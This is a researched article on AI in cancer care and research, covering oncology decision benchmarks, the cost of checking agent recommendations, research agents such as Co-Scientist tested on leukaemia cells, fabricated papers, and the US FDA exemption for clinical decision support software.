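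At an error rate of 7 percent, the oncologist's review matters. By the formula for reviewers' errors, an oncologist who wrongly overrides 2 percent of the tool's right answers still reduces the total number of errors if she catches more than about 27 percent of its mistakes. The tool can list a drug for her patient's mutation, but she has to make the harder decision of whether he is fit enough to take it and whether he should have surgery or another drug first. Dana-Farber offers the tool for research only.

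### Nine models and 2,005 decisions

The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark tests a wider range of decisions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 2,005 questions. Of these, 1,586 came from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, and 419 came from published reports of patients with bowel cancer. A fixed program, not another LLM, graded the answers.

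All the models failed to give a fully correct answer to the same 845 questions, or 42.1 percent of the total. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on the guideline questions, answered 37.2 percent of them correctly. The table leaves out two small categories with 72 questions in total.

| Decision | Questions | No model correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deal with several permitted options on one pathway | 920 | 21.7% |
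| Ask for missing information, such as a gene test | 348 | 47.4% |
| Choose the right pathway, such as surgery or drugs for liver cancer | 110 | 64.5% |
| Move to another part of the guideline, for example when breast cancer spreads to the brain | 136 | 77.2% |
| Reproduce the treatment in a published bowel cancer case | 419 | 66.3% |

The models did worst when they first had to work out which part of a guideline applied. An oncologist would struggle to notice such an error by checking the recommendation against the passage beside it, because the drug and dose could match the passage exactly even if the patient belonged on a different pathway. She would have to think about which pathway fits the patient before reading the advice.

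Asking a second model would not help much with these shared failures. On 50.7 percent of all the questions, at least one of the best three models was correct, and adding the other six raised this only to 57.9 percent. Achieving even these rates in practice would require someone who can tell which model is right.

The 42 percent figure probably overstates how often the models would mislead a doctor. The bowel cancer questions count an answer as wrong if it differs from what the patient's doctor did, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. On the guideline questions alone, the figure is 35.7 percent. The grading is also strict, and all nine models received partial credit on 481 of the 845 unsolved questions. When two oncologists checked samples of the grades, one disagreed with 9 percent of the "partial" grades. If 9 percent of all partial grades should have been "correct" and the mistakes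 were independent, a question with nine partial grades would have a 57 percent chance of including at least one answer that deserved full credit. The real effect is probably much smaller, because most answers to the unsolved questions scored close to zero. Two other oncologists separately checked 80 unsolved questions and agreed that the reference answer was wrong in only two.

No oncologists answered the same questions in the study, so it can't show how far the models fall short of oncologists. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fixing the failures depends more on redesigning the system than on adding training data, but they did not train any models to test this.

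#### The right step without a decision

In 3.1 to 9.1 percent of questions, depending on the model, the reasoning included the correct next step but the final answer was incorrect. For example, the reasoning might contain the fact that a patient's RAS result determines the choice of drug, while the final answer lists several regimens without choosing one. An oncologist could still use the correct part, but only by reading the reasoning as well as the final answer.

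Zhang and colleagues call these failures of decision rather than knowledge, but that is hard to judge from their account. They write that the problem often arose when a guideline allowed two or three regimens and the model asked for more information instead of choosing one. Elsewhere they write that when several options are permitted, the model must ask for more information before acting. Some of the hesitation may therefore have been reasonable.

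Being too decisive is more clearly dangerous. In about 21 percent of the guideline questions, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted without necessary information or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The other seven models did so in 4.2 to 7.7 percent.

### Ninety-five minutes to check one answer

*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on real patients' records instead of separate decisions. The study used summaries of 72 patients at a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, with 18 at each of the four stages of breast cancer. It compared single LLMs with systems that could search the web and the medical literature, and with teams of agents that divided the work into drugs, surgery, radiotherapy and further tests.

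Another LLM graded each answer against a list of criteria, adding points for good advice and deducting them for bad advice. If the criteria for good advice were worth 60 points for a patient, an answer that earned 42 and lost 6 for an unsafe suggestion would score 0.60. The best system, in which Claude Opus 4.8 created its own team of agents and a separate agent checked the facts, scored 0.594 on average. Its answers therefore omitted or contradicted much of what the criteria called for, though the score doesn't mean that 59 percent of its recommendations were right.

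Searching and teamwork improved some models' scores and lowered others', perhaps because weaker models are worse at choosing sources and applying them to the patient. Average scores were highest for stage I cancer (0.545) and lowest for stage III (0.441), where doctors have more treatments to combine and put in order. But there were only 18 patients at each stage, so chance could easily explain the difference.

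In a smaller part of the study, one oncologist checked every claim in ten answers from a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found 75 errors. This is the study's most useful result for judging human review.

| Error | Number in ten answers |
|---|---:|
| Wrong reason for a right recommendation | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
| Source doesn't support the claim | 12 |
| Missing recommendation | 12 |
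| Overconfident statement | 8 |
| Incomplete reason | 5 |
| Outdated claim | 4 |
| Invented reference | 2 |

Each answer had on average 2.7 wrong or missing recommendations, so approving them unread would have been unsafe. But checking them took 15 hours and 45 minutes, or about 95 minutes per patient. At that rate, checking five answers would take an oncologist a full eight-hour day. Almeida and colleagues note that doctors might prefer to search trusted sources themselves.

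An oncologist treating the patient would not need to check every reference, and she would already know much of the case. She could decide on a plan first and then check only the advice that differed from it. But the errors in the tool's reasons would remain, and they could mislead her about a later patient. The count may also be too low, because it depends on a single oncologist and nobody measured what that oncologist missed.

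### Agreement with a tumour board

Researchers often judge AI treatment advice by how often it matches the decision of a tumour board or an oncologist. This measure can mislead because agreement depends partly on local practice. In an unpublished Danish study, recommendations from IBM's Watson for Oncology matched the local doctors' in about 33 percent of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. Elsewhere, agreement reached 96 percent for some cancers, according to Scientific American. Differences between the patients may also account for some of the gap. Doctors disagree most about what to do after the first treatment has failed, because the evidence is weaker.

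Scoring AI tools by how often they agree with a tumour board can favour the worse tool. Suppose a board discusses 100 patients. For 70, there is one right treatment, and the board chooses it. For the other 30, two treatments are equally good. One tool chooses correctly for all 70 but picks the board's option for only half of the other 30, so it agrees in 85 cases. A second tool has learned the board's habits and matches it on all 30, but recommends a dangerous drug for five of the 70. It agrees in 95 cases, so it scores higher.

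The result also depends on what counts as agreement. *Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* describes an early test in which every answer from GPT-3.5 included at least one treatment that followed the guidelines, but 34.3 percent also included at least one that did not. In another study, GPT-3.5 listed a median of 7.5 treatments per patient, while the reference list had 4. A longer list is more likely to contain the board's choice, but the oncologist still has to pick out that choice. GPT-4 later matched the reference in 57 percent of cases by itself and 84 percent with added context.

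Even perfect agreement would show only that a tool can copy what doctors already do. If a board still recommends an older treatment, a tool that suggests a newer, better one loses points. The study by Almeida and colleagues has this problem to some extent, because its patients attended the clinic between 2023 and 2025 and its criteria drew on doctors' decisions from that period. However, the model that wrote the criteria could also search current literature.

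Researchers can't tell whether an AI tool's advice is good simply by checking whether patients whose treatment matched it lived longer. Oncologists often depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail or has kidney disease. Those patients would probably do worse whatever treatment they received, so the tool's advice would look good even if following it would have harmed them.

### Matching patients to clinical trials

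When software suggests clinical trials, staff usually check for wrong matches but not for missed trials. Suppose eight open trials would suit a patient, and the tool lists five of them plus three for which she doesn't qualify. Trial staff read the entry criteria and remove the three wrong matches, but nobody looks for the three suitable trials the tool left out. Those omissions could deprive her of a treatment, whereas the wrong matches would mostly have wasted time.

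A small study at one hospital, *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models to Recommend Head and Neck Cancer*, found that GPT-4 with retrieval did moderately well at matching the clinical trials physicians recommended. It was more precise when a trial depended on a biomarker, which gives the search something specific to look for. The physicians' lists are an imperfect standard, since doctors may also forget suitable trials. To count the trials the tool misses, a hospital could have staff who haven't seen the tool's suggestions search the full list of trials for a random sample of patients.

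### Testing the advice on patients

Jun, Zhang, Almeida and their colleagues all scored what the software wrote, not what oncologists did with the advice or how patients fared. More than 50 hospitals had agreed to use Watson before IBM had completed any study of Watson's effect on patients. Andrew Norden, who had recently left IBM, rejected the idea that the company should have run a clinical trial before selling the product, and asked STAT's reporters whether anyone had run a randomised trial of parachutes. But a treatment tool's benefit is less obvious than a parachute's, because the tool may tell oncologists what they already know or persuade them to make a mistake.

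Dougherty reports that Van Allen wants clinical trials of such tools, including the one his team hopes to build next. The Kenyan trial of an LLM in primary care shows that a large trial is feasible. In oncology, researchers could randomly assign patients to have their oncologists plan treatment with or without the tool. A panel that didn't know each patient's group would then judge whether the plan contained a serious error. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in such errors from 2 to 1 percent of plans, the trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group.

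The researchers should also record the tool's advice for patients whose oncologists don't see it. They could then compare the tool alone, the oncologist alone and the two together without treating anyone based on the tool's advice alone. They could also use these records to count how many of the tool's errors oncologists corrected and how many of its right answers they rejected. If they measured only the final plans, they could not distinguish a tool that was nearly always right from one whose mistakes oncologists caught.

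To test trial-matching software, researchers could compare how many eligible patients join a trial with and without it. They would have that result within months, whereas survival data may take years.

### Sending doubtful cases to a human

Clinicians cannot spend 95 minutes checking every answer, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that software detect when a case is beyond its ability and pass it to a clinician. Chen and Gale would instead have the oncologist review every prescription. A hospital could combine the two approaches by having the oncologist approve every plan but spend most of her time on the doubtful ones.

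In *TumorBoard*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a multi-agent system for brain tumours with a final safety check that can hold back a recommendation and ask for human review. The check reduced harmful recommendations from 11.7 to 3.9 percent but increased unnecessary referrals by 4.3 percentage points. In 1,000 cases, that would mean 78 fewer harmful recommendations and 43 more unnecessary reviews, a trade-off that seems well worth it. However, the study is weak evidence because it is a preprint that used public data and written scenarios, and its listed authors work in computing and engineering departments, not hospitals.

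The main difficulty is the other 39 harmful recommendations, which the system released as safe. When the researchers removed important findings from the records, the system held back 84.2 percent of unsafe cases and released the rest, about one in six. An oncologist who had learned to concentrate on flagged cases would probably check the released cases less carefully than if the system did not flag cases at all.

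A model can request help only if it detects that something is missing, and the benchmark suggests that LLMs are poor at this. The best model was fully correct on only 24.1 percent of the questions that tested whether it would request a specific missing fact. Comparing several models' answers and referring disagreements to an oncologist would catch some errors, but not those that all the models make.

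A hospital could instead refer cases to an oncologist based on facts it can check without the model's judgement. It could require a full review whenever a gene test is missing, a first treatment has failed or more than one guideline applies. These rules would have stopped the tool from recommending an EGFR drug to the woman with no RAS result. They would not help if her record contained another patient's result, or if the cancer had spread to her brain and nobody had scanned it yet.

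The hospital would also have to retest its referral system whenever the vendor changed the model. In the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped with a request for more evidence 155 times, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did so only four times.

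## AI agents in cancer research and the scientist's part

A bad idea in the laboratory usually leads only to a failed experiment, so researchers can give AI agents more freedom than clinicians can. Several groups have built agents that propose drugs, plan experiments or analyse results. Google's Co-Scientist is one of the best documented, and its developers have tested some of its ideas on leukaemia cells.

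### A tournament of hypotheses

Co-Scientist is a group of agents that all run on Google's Gemini model, each with its own instructions. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, papers or ideas of her own. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe how a supervisor agent then divides the work among six others:

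- The Generation agent searches the web for papers and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between experts.
- The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. A quick check discards obviously flawed ideas, a fuller one searches the literature, and a third splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner. For the leading ones, it simulates a debate first.
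- The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that they are more likely to meet each other.
- The Evolution agent writes new versions of the leaders by combining, simplifying or repairing them. The old versions stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.
- The Meta-review agent collects the criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. At the end it writes an overview for the scientist.

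The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected result for hypothesis A against hypothesis B depends on the difference between their ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200. Against a hypothesis rated 1,400, the Elo formula gives it a 24 percent chance of winning. If a match can change a rating by at most 32 points, a common setting in chess, the new hypothesis gains 24 points if it wins, while the higher-rated one gains only 8 if it wins.

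Across 203 research goals, hypotheses that Co-Scientist produced later had higher ratings than those it produced earlier. But Gemini, the model Co-Scientist is built on, also judges the hypotheses, so rising ratings show only that the system gets better at producing ideas that Gemini prefers. Human experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals, and Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best. Random ranks would average 2.5 and would do at least as well as Co-Scientist about 40 percent of the time. Gottweis and colleagues call Co-Scientist the experts' preferred system, but they also say the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

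The automated reviews were not very good at recognising correct answers either. The reviews scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 60 percent of the time on a dataset the team had built, and about 63 percent of the time on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 50 percent by chance. These tests used Gemini 2.0, and newer models would probably do better, but because the reviews were so weak, a lot depended on the people who chose what to test.

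### From 2,300 drugs to five

Acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) is an aggressive blood cancer with few good treatments once it returns. The researchers asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might work against it. This approach, called drug repurposing, can save years because doctors already know a lot about the drugs' safety.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Write the research goal | An expert clinician, in less than an hour |
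| Propose and rank drugs from a list of 2,300 | Co-Scientist |
| Choose five of the 30 top-ranked proposals | Oncologists, in about three hours |
| Choose the cells to test them on | A clinical expert, drawing on Co-Scientist's reasoning |
| Run the tests | Laboratory scientists |

AACR's article on research agents says that a panel of 30 experts assessed the proposals, but according to the paper itself, Gottweis and colleagues showed 30 proposals to expert oncologists.

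The oncologists preferred drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse and resistance to treatment. They chose binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate, and the first three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, worked at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four types of leukaemia cell, and affected the non-leukaemia control cells only at much higher concentrations.

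Binimetinib had already been tested in AML, in a trial of patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, and had shown limited benefit. Co-Scientist proposed it for patients who had not yet had any treatment, a use the cell tests could not assess. Cerivastatin is an odd choice because of its safety record. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it in 2001 after patients died of muscle breakdown.

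In a second round, the researchers asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML and gave it no expert feedback. Experts still picked the three drugs to test, and only KIRA6 had much effect. The table gives the concentration that inhibited each cell type by half, so a lower number means the cells were more sensitive.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---:|
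| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells. A useful drug should harm leukaemia cells at concentrations that spare others, and KIRA6 clearly did this for only one of four types. In HL-60 and MOLM-13, a concentration high enough to work would already have harmed the control cells. The researchers also tested seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, but in KG-1a cells some combinations worked less well than the drugs' separate effects would suggest.

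### What three out of five can show

Three successes in five tests are compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 percent. Even a precise rate would be hard to interpret, because the study did not compare Co-Scientist's drugs with drugs that oncologists had chosen without it, or with drugs drawn at random from the same list. Many drugs inhibit cancer cells in a dish at some concentration. Three out of five would be impressive if only one in ten random drugs passed the same test, but close to what chance would produce if half of them did.

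The oncologists' contribution is just as unclear. They chose five of the 30 proposals, and the paper reports no tests of the other 25. They may have picked the few good ideas from a poor list, or the whole list may have been good and their three hours unnecessary.

A fair test would compare Co-Scientist's own top choices, experts' choices and random choices, without telling the laboratory staff which was which. The researchers would need about 60 drugs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 30 percent from one of 10 percent. Testing that many is much more work than testing five, but such cell tests are routine.

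The leukaemia results come from cell tests, not from animals or patients. Gottweis and colleagues describe these tests as an early check and warn that a drug may still not reach the cancer in sufficient amounts, may damage other tissue, or may fail because the bone marrow around the leukaemia protects it. The scientists who took part say Co-Scientist saved the experts days or even weeks of work, but they did not measure how long the same task took without it.

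### Three AI picks against two of Peltz's

Gary Peltz of Stanford University compared Co-Scientist's choice of drug targets with his own, though for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, rather than cancer. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how changes in the packaging and chemical marking of DNA might contribute to scarring. It suggested blocking HDAC, BRD4 and DNMT1, three proteins involved in these changes. Peltz reviewed the literature himself and chose two others, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

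The team added a substance that causes scarring to organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells, and then tested drugs against all five targets on them. The drugs against HDAC and BRD4 reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 drug did not work and was toxic, and the drugs against Peltz's two picks did not reduce scarring.

Co-Scientist therefore scored two out of three, and Peltz scored none out of two. If exactly two of the five targets were good and chance alone decided who had picked them, both would be among the AI's three picks 30 percent of the time. Peltz was also only one scientist, and he co-wrote both papers with Google employees. A different expert might have chosen HDAC. Vorinostat, the drug that blocked it, is an approved cancer medicine. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered the drug for liver fibrosis, but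 in the next sentence they cite earlier experiments in which it reduced scarring in rodents.

The suggestion is still useful despite that earlier evidence, because it picked out a neglected result from thousands of papers. EZH2, one of Peltz's own picks, had also worked in mice. But the earlier evidence suggests that Co-Scientist's strength here was searching and selecting rather than discovering something new. Another limitation is that the organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease.

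### Robin, Biomni and C2S-Scale

Robin, from the AI company FutureHouse, goes further than Co-Scientist by also analysing the experiments. Its agents search the literature, propose a hypothesis and an experiment, interpret the data and revise the hypothesis. Ghareeb and Chang (2025) report that Robin proposed treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, with ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use. Robin had suggested treating the disease by helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and ripasudil did this in laboratory tests.

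Ghareeb and Chang describe Robin as automating the key intellectual steps of science, but people still did much of the work. According to AACR's article, experts judged which of Robin's ideas were most feasible, Robin could not yet write experimental protocols precisely enough to carry out, and its data-analysis agent, Finch, needed very careful instructions from specialists. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts working on the same raw data later confirmed Finch's conclusions. FutureHouse estimates that Robin cut the time needed to reach a testable idea, not counting experiments, from more than 300 hours to less than two. The result is limited evidence of how Robin would do on cancer.

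Stanford's Biomni is more of a general assistant. Jure Leskovec's group connected an agent to biomedical databases, software and modelling tools so it can do tasks such as comparing survival between types of breast cancer. Leskovec told AACR that it could give laboratories outside the leading universities access to expertise they lack. His team says Biomni has a limited capacity for "deep biological thinking" and may give too little weight to foundational papers. Biomni has since become a company with venture capital funding.

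C2S-Scale, which Google and Yale University announced in October 2025, is a predictive model rather than an agent. It represents a cell as a "sentence", a list of genes in order of activity, and predicts how a drug would change that list. The researchers used it to look for a way to make tumours more visible to the immune system, which recognises many cancer cells by the protein fragments on their surface.

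They simulated more than 4,000 drugs to find one that would increase this display only when a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this. According to Google's announcement, silmitasertib alone had no effect on human cells in the laboratory, a low dose of the immune signal interferon had a modest effect, and the two together increased the display by about 50 percent. This is a more demanding test than checking whether a drug kills leukaemia cells, because silmitasertib had to have no effect alone but work in combination. However, it tested only one prediction, in cultured cells.

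### Which errors a laboratory catches

Clinicians who review an AI's advice often miss its mistakes. In research, an experiment can expose a mistake that nobody noticed, because leukaemia cells that don't respond to a drug will survive even if the agent and the scientist expected it to work. If a false result gets through, peer reviewers may object, another laboratory may fail to repeat it, and the drug still has to go through animal studies and early trials before it is widely used in patients.

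These checks take time and money, and agents can produce ideas much faster than laboratories can test them. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a cell test detects 80 percent of the drugs that work and wrongly passes 5 percent of those that don't.

| | Experts propose 100 drugs | An agent proposes 1,000 drugs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drugs that really work | 10 | 10 |
| Working drugs that pass the test | 8 | 8 |
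| Useless drugs that pass the test | 4 or 5 | about 50 |
| Share of passes that are real | 64% | 14% |

The agent's list contains as many good drugs, but most of the drugs that pass are now false leads. Repeating the test on the 58 or so that passed would leave about six real drugs and two or three false ones. Replication can therefore make a long list of weak ideas useful, but it takes more than a thousand tests instead of a hundred. An agent that ranks its ideas well avoids most of these extra tests, so it matters how well Co-Scientist ranks its ideas.

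Data analysis is more worrying, because researchers may never run an experiment that would expose a wrong analysis. Suppose an agent studies the records of 1,000 breast cancer patients to see whether a drug given six months after surgery prolongs life. The drug has no effect. A hundred patients die in the first six months, before they could have received it. Half of the remaining 900 then receive it, and 10 percent of each half die during the following years.

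The agent compares patients who received the drug with those who didn't. Of the 450 treated patients, 45 (10 percent) died, compared with 145 (26 percent) of the other 550. The drug appears to cut deaths by more than half, but only because patients had to survive for six months to get it. The code runs without errors, the graph looks convincing, and oncologists would like to believe the result.

A randomised trial would correct this mistake, but it might take years, and if doctors already use the drug, nobody may run one. The agent's result could then influence treatment without passing any of the checks a new drug faces. A scientist who asks when the agent started counting deaths would find the problem in minutes. Research groups could also test an agent on records with randomly invented treatment dates, where a sound analysis should find no benefit.

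### Two papers that the original authors rejected

The best recent test of agents' research judgement comes from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's version as they would any submission.

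They chose this method because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, in both 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that are accepted.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the 11 colleagues who made predictions on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' initial hypotheses were also similar to the original authors'.

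The agents' judgement was much worse. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked, and both papers were built on negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. Automated reviewers repeatedly raised many of the same objections as human reviewers, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction.

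Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents misrepresented data, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In cancer research, though, giving up too early would be a serious fault. If a drug works in 30 percent of tumours and an agent tries it on five tumour samples, there is about a one in six chance that none will respond. If the agent then discards the drug, it will report an honest negative result that probably nobody will check.

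Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew an AI had written them. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The study was also about machine learning, so it doesn't measure how agents would do in biology.

Co-Scientist did better on one unpublished question in biology. Researchers asked it how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between bacterial species, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched what they had already found in the laboratory. But they had chosen a question with a definite, one-sentence answer, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when they had enough of it.

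### Fabricated papers in the cancer literature

Research agents learn about cancer mainly by reading papers, and some of those papers are fake. Businesses called paper mills sell made-up studies to researchers who need publications. In a 2026 *BMJ* study, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of papers retracted because of suspected links to paper mills. The model flagged more than 250,000 of about 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, or almost 10 percent.

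A 10 percent flag rate does not mean that 10 percent of cancer papers are fabricated, because the model detects similar wording and may flag honest authors who write formulaic English. For example, if it caught 90 percent of fabricated papers and wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine ones, a flag rate of 10 percent would imply that about 6 percent were fabricated. The model would also miss fakes written in a new style. Still, even a few percent of 2.6 million papers is tens of thousands.

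An agent may be especially vulnerable to fake studies because it also checks its ideas by searching the literature. Co-Scientist's Reflection agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.1 out of 10 without a search tool, and a much more accurate 2.4 with one. But the same search could make a false idea look well supported. If a paper mill has sold eight studies claiming that a certain gene drives bowel cancer, the agent may find eight apparently independent confirmations. A specialist might know that no respected laboratory has ever reported the effect.

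Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable papers could lead Co-Scientist to repeat false findings. They add that the system relies on open-access papers and rarely sees negative results, so it may propose a drug that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned without publishing. They want future agents to trace each claim to the figure or data behind it. Tracing claims this way would help with exaggerated conclusions but not with invented data.

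There is little direct evidence on how often fabricated papers mislead these agents. Researchers could measure this by adding fake studies to a private collection of papers and seeing how much the agent's rankings change. In drug repurposing, the usual result of a misled agent is a wasted cell test. A literature review written by an agent is riskier, since readers may rely on it without testing anything.

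### Whether the scientist's part is temporary

Most developers say they want to help scientists, not replace them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Towards an AI co-scientist* that they did not aim to automate science completely. Guan and colleagues say that such tools should augment human reasoning and leave scientists in control of discovery. When *Nature* published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers in May 2026, Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), said both teams emphasised that a scientist would always be in the loop. The journal's accompanying editorial was titled *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*.

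The Co-Scientist paper suggests that linking the system to automated laboratories could eventually create a "closed-loop, autonomous system" that proposes ideas, tests them and learns from the results. By August, a Google team had taken a step in that direction. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used Co-Scientist, connected to a semi-automated chemical reactor, to design a way of making MXenes, a family of very thin materials. The product shared key structural features with MXenes.

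When developers say what a tool is for, they are describing a design choice that can change. The scientist's part also includes several jobs, and people may stop doing some sooner than others. Handling samples is the easiest to imagine without people. *The more you automate, the less you see* describes a "Robot Scientist" that identified the functions of yeast genes by itself, long before LLMs. Coding and running computer experiments may soon follow, since Kirgis's agents already did this without help.

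Scientists still seem to be needed to choose what to test and to judge when the results are sufficient, but the evidence for this is limited and will soon be out of date. Co-Scientist's published results come from Gemini 2.0, which is several generations old. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models. If the original authors began to accept the agents' work, that would be good evidence that this part of the scientist's job is temporary too, at least in machine learning. People would still have to decide which diseases deserve funding.

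For cancer drugs, a laboratory could start with a smaller test, comparing the agent's top five from the 30 leukaemia proposals, or from a similar new list, with five chosen by oncologists. It would need to repeat this with enough lists to rule out luck. If the agent's choices did equally well, there would be little reason to spend three hours of oncologists' time choosing drugs for a cell test. The case for their review would remain stronger at the next stage, deciding which drug is worth giving to a patient.

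## Who is responsible when a clinician approves an AI's output

In the United States, software that suggests a cancer treatment may be exempt from regulation as a medical device if an oncologist can check the suggestion and makes the decision herself. If she follows a bad suggestion, she is the person her patient is most likely to sue. Regulators rely on her review to protect patients, and a court may treat that same review as a reason to hold her responsible.

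### The American exemption for decision support

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the U.S. Code, a software function is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
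- It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

The last condition is close to a legal definition of a copilot, but it concerns the software's intended use and what it makes possible, not what clinicians do with it. In the Brazilian study of breast cancer agents, an oncologist needed about 95 minutes to check one answer. With a tool like that, she could have access to every source and still not have time to review them between patients.

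Software that reads mammograms or CT scans fails the first condition, even if a radiologist makes every decision. The American College of Radiology notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still oversees any function that analyses images to produce diagnostic recommendations. A regulation reproduced by FindLaw covers even programs that only direct a clinician's attention to a possible breast lesion or lung nodule. The statute includes no reason for excluding images. One plausible reason is that a radiologist can't check a score calculated from pixels the way an oncologist can compare a drug recommendation with the guideline behind it. If she looks at the image herself, she is making a new reading rather than reviewing the basis for the score.

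### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced guidance from 2022. Under the old version, software that recommended a single option counted as a device, so developers had to list alternatives even when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA now applies "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software still counts as a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA can withdraw this discretion.

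Some of the guidance's examples come in pairs, which Gonzalez and Newberger, Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* and the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describe:

| What the software does | The FDA may leave it alone if | The FDA regulates it if |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment | It uses the diagnosis, and the provider finalises the plan | It also analyses PET scans |
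| Recommends an approved antibiotic | It uses the patient's history | It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a summary and suggests a diagnosis after a scan | It uses the radiologist's findings, and a provider is in the loop | It analyses the scan itself |
| Predicts cardiovascular events | It uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts an event in the next 24 hours |

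By the same logic, a tool that proposes chemotherapy based on the pathologist's written report might qualify, but not if it also analyzes the biopsy slide.

A company can therefore change how closely the FDA regulates a product by changing the human's role. Suppose a program recommends a drug for bowel cancer. In one version, it shows the guideline passage and leaves the prescription to the oncologist. In another, the same model places the order itself. The first version may be exempt, but the second would probably count as a device because it does more than recommend. The model is equally accurate in both, but the first could reach hospitals without the FDA checking how often it is wrong.

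In deciding whether a product qualifies for the exemption, the FDA also considers how automated the software is and whether the decision is urgent, because a rushed clinician may accept a suggestion without reviewing it. Calling the product a copilot is therefore not enough. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency supports this concern about automation bias with only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. This criticism of the guidance is fair, but newer medical experiments, such as Dratsch's with mammograms, support the concern.

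Congress also let the FDA bring exempt software back under device rules. The agency must first find that serious harm is reasonably likely, publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It has to consider, among other things, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the software's recommendations.

The guidance never mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a step to promote AI. The law firm Covington says this leaves unclear how the agency will treat chatbots for clinicians. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI, but Covington's later note, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), finds that the discussion paper doesn't settle which tools are devices either.

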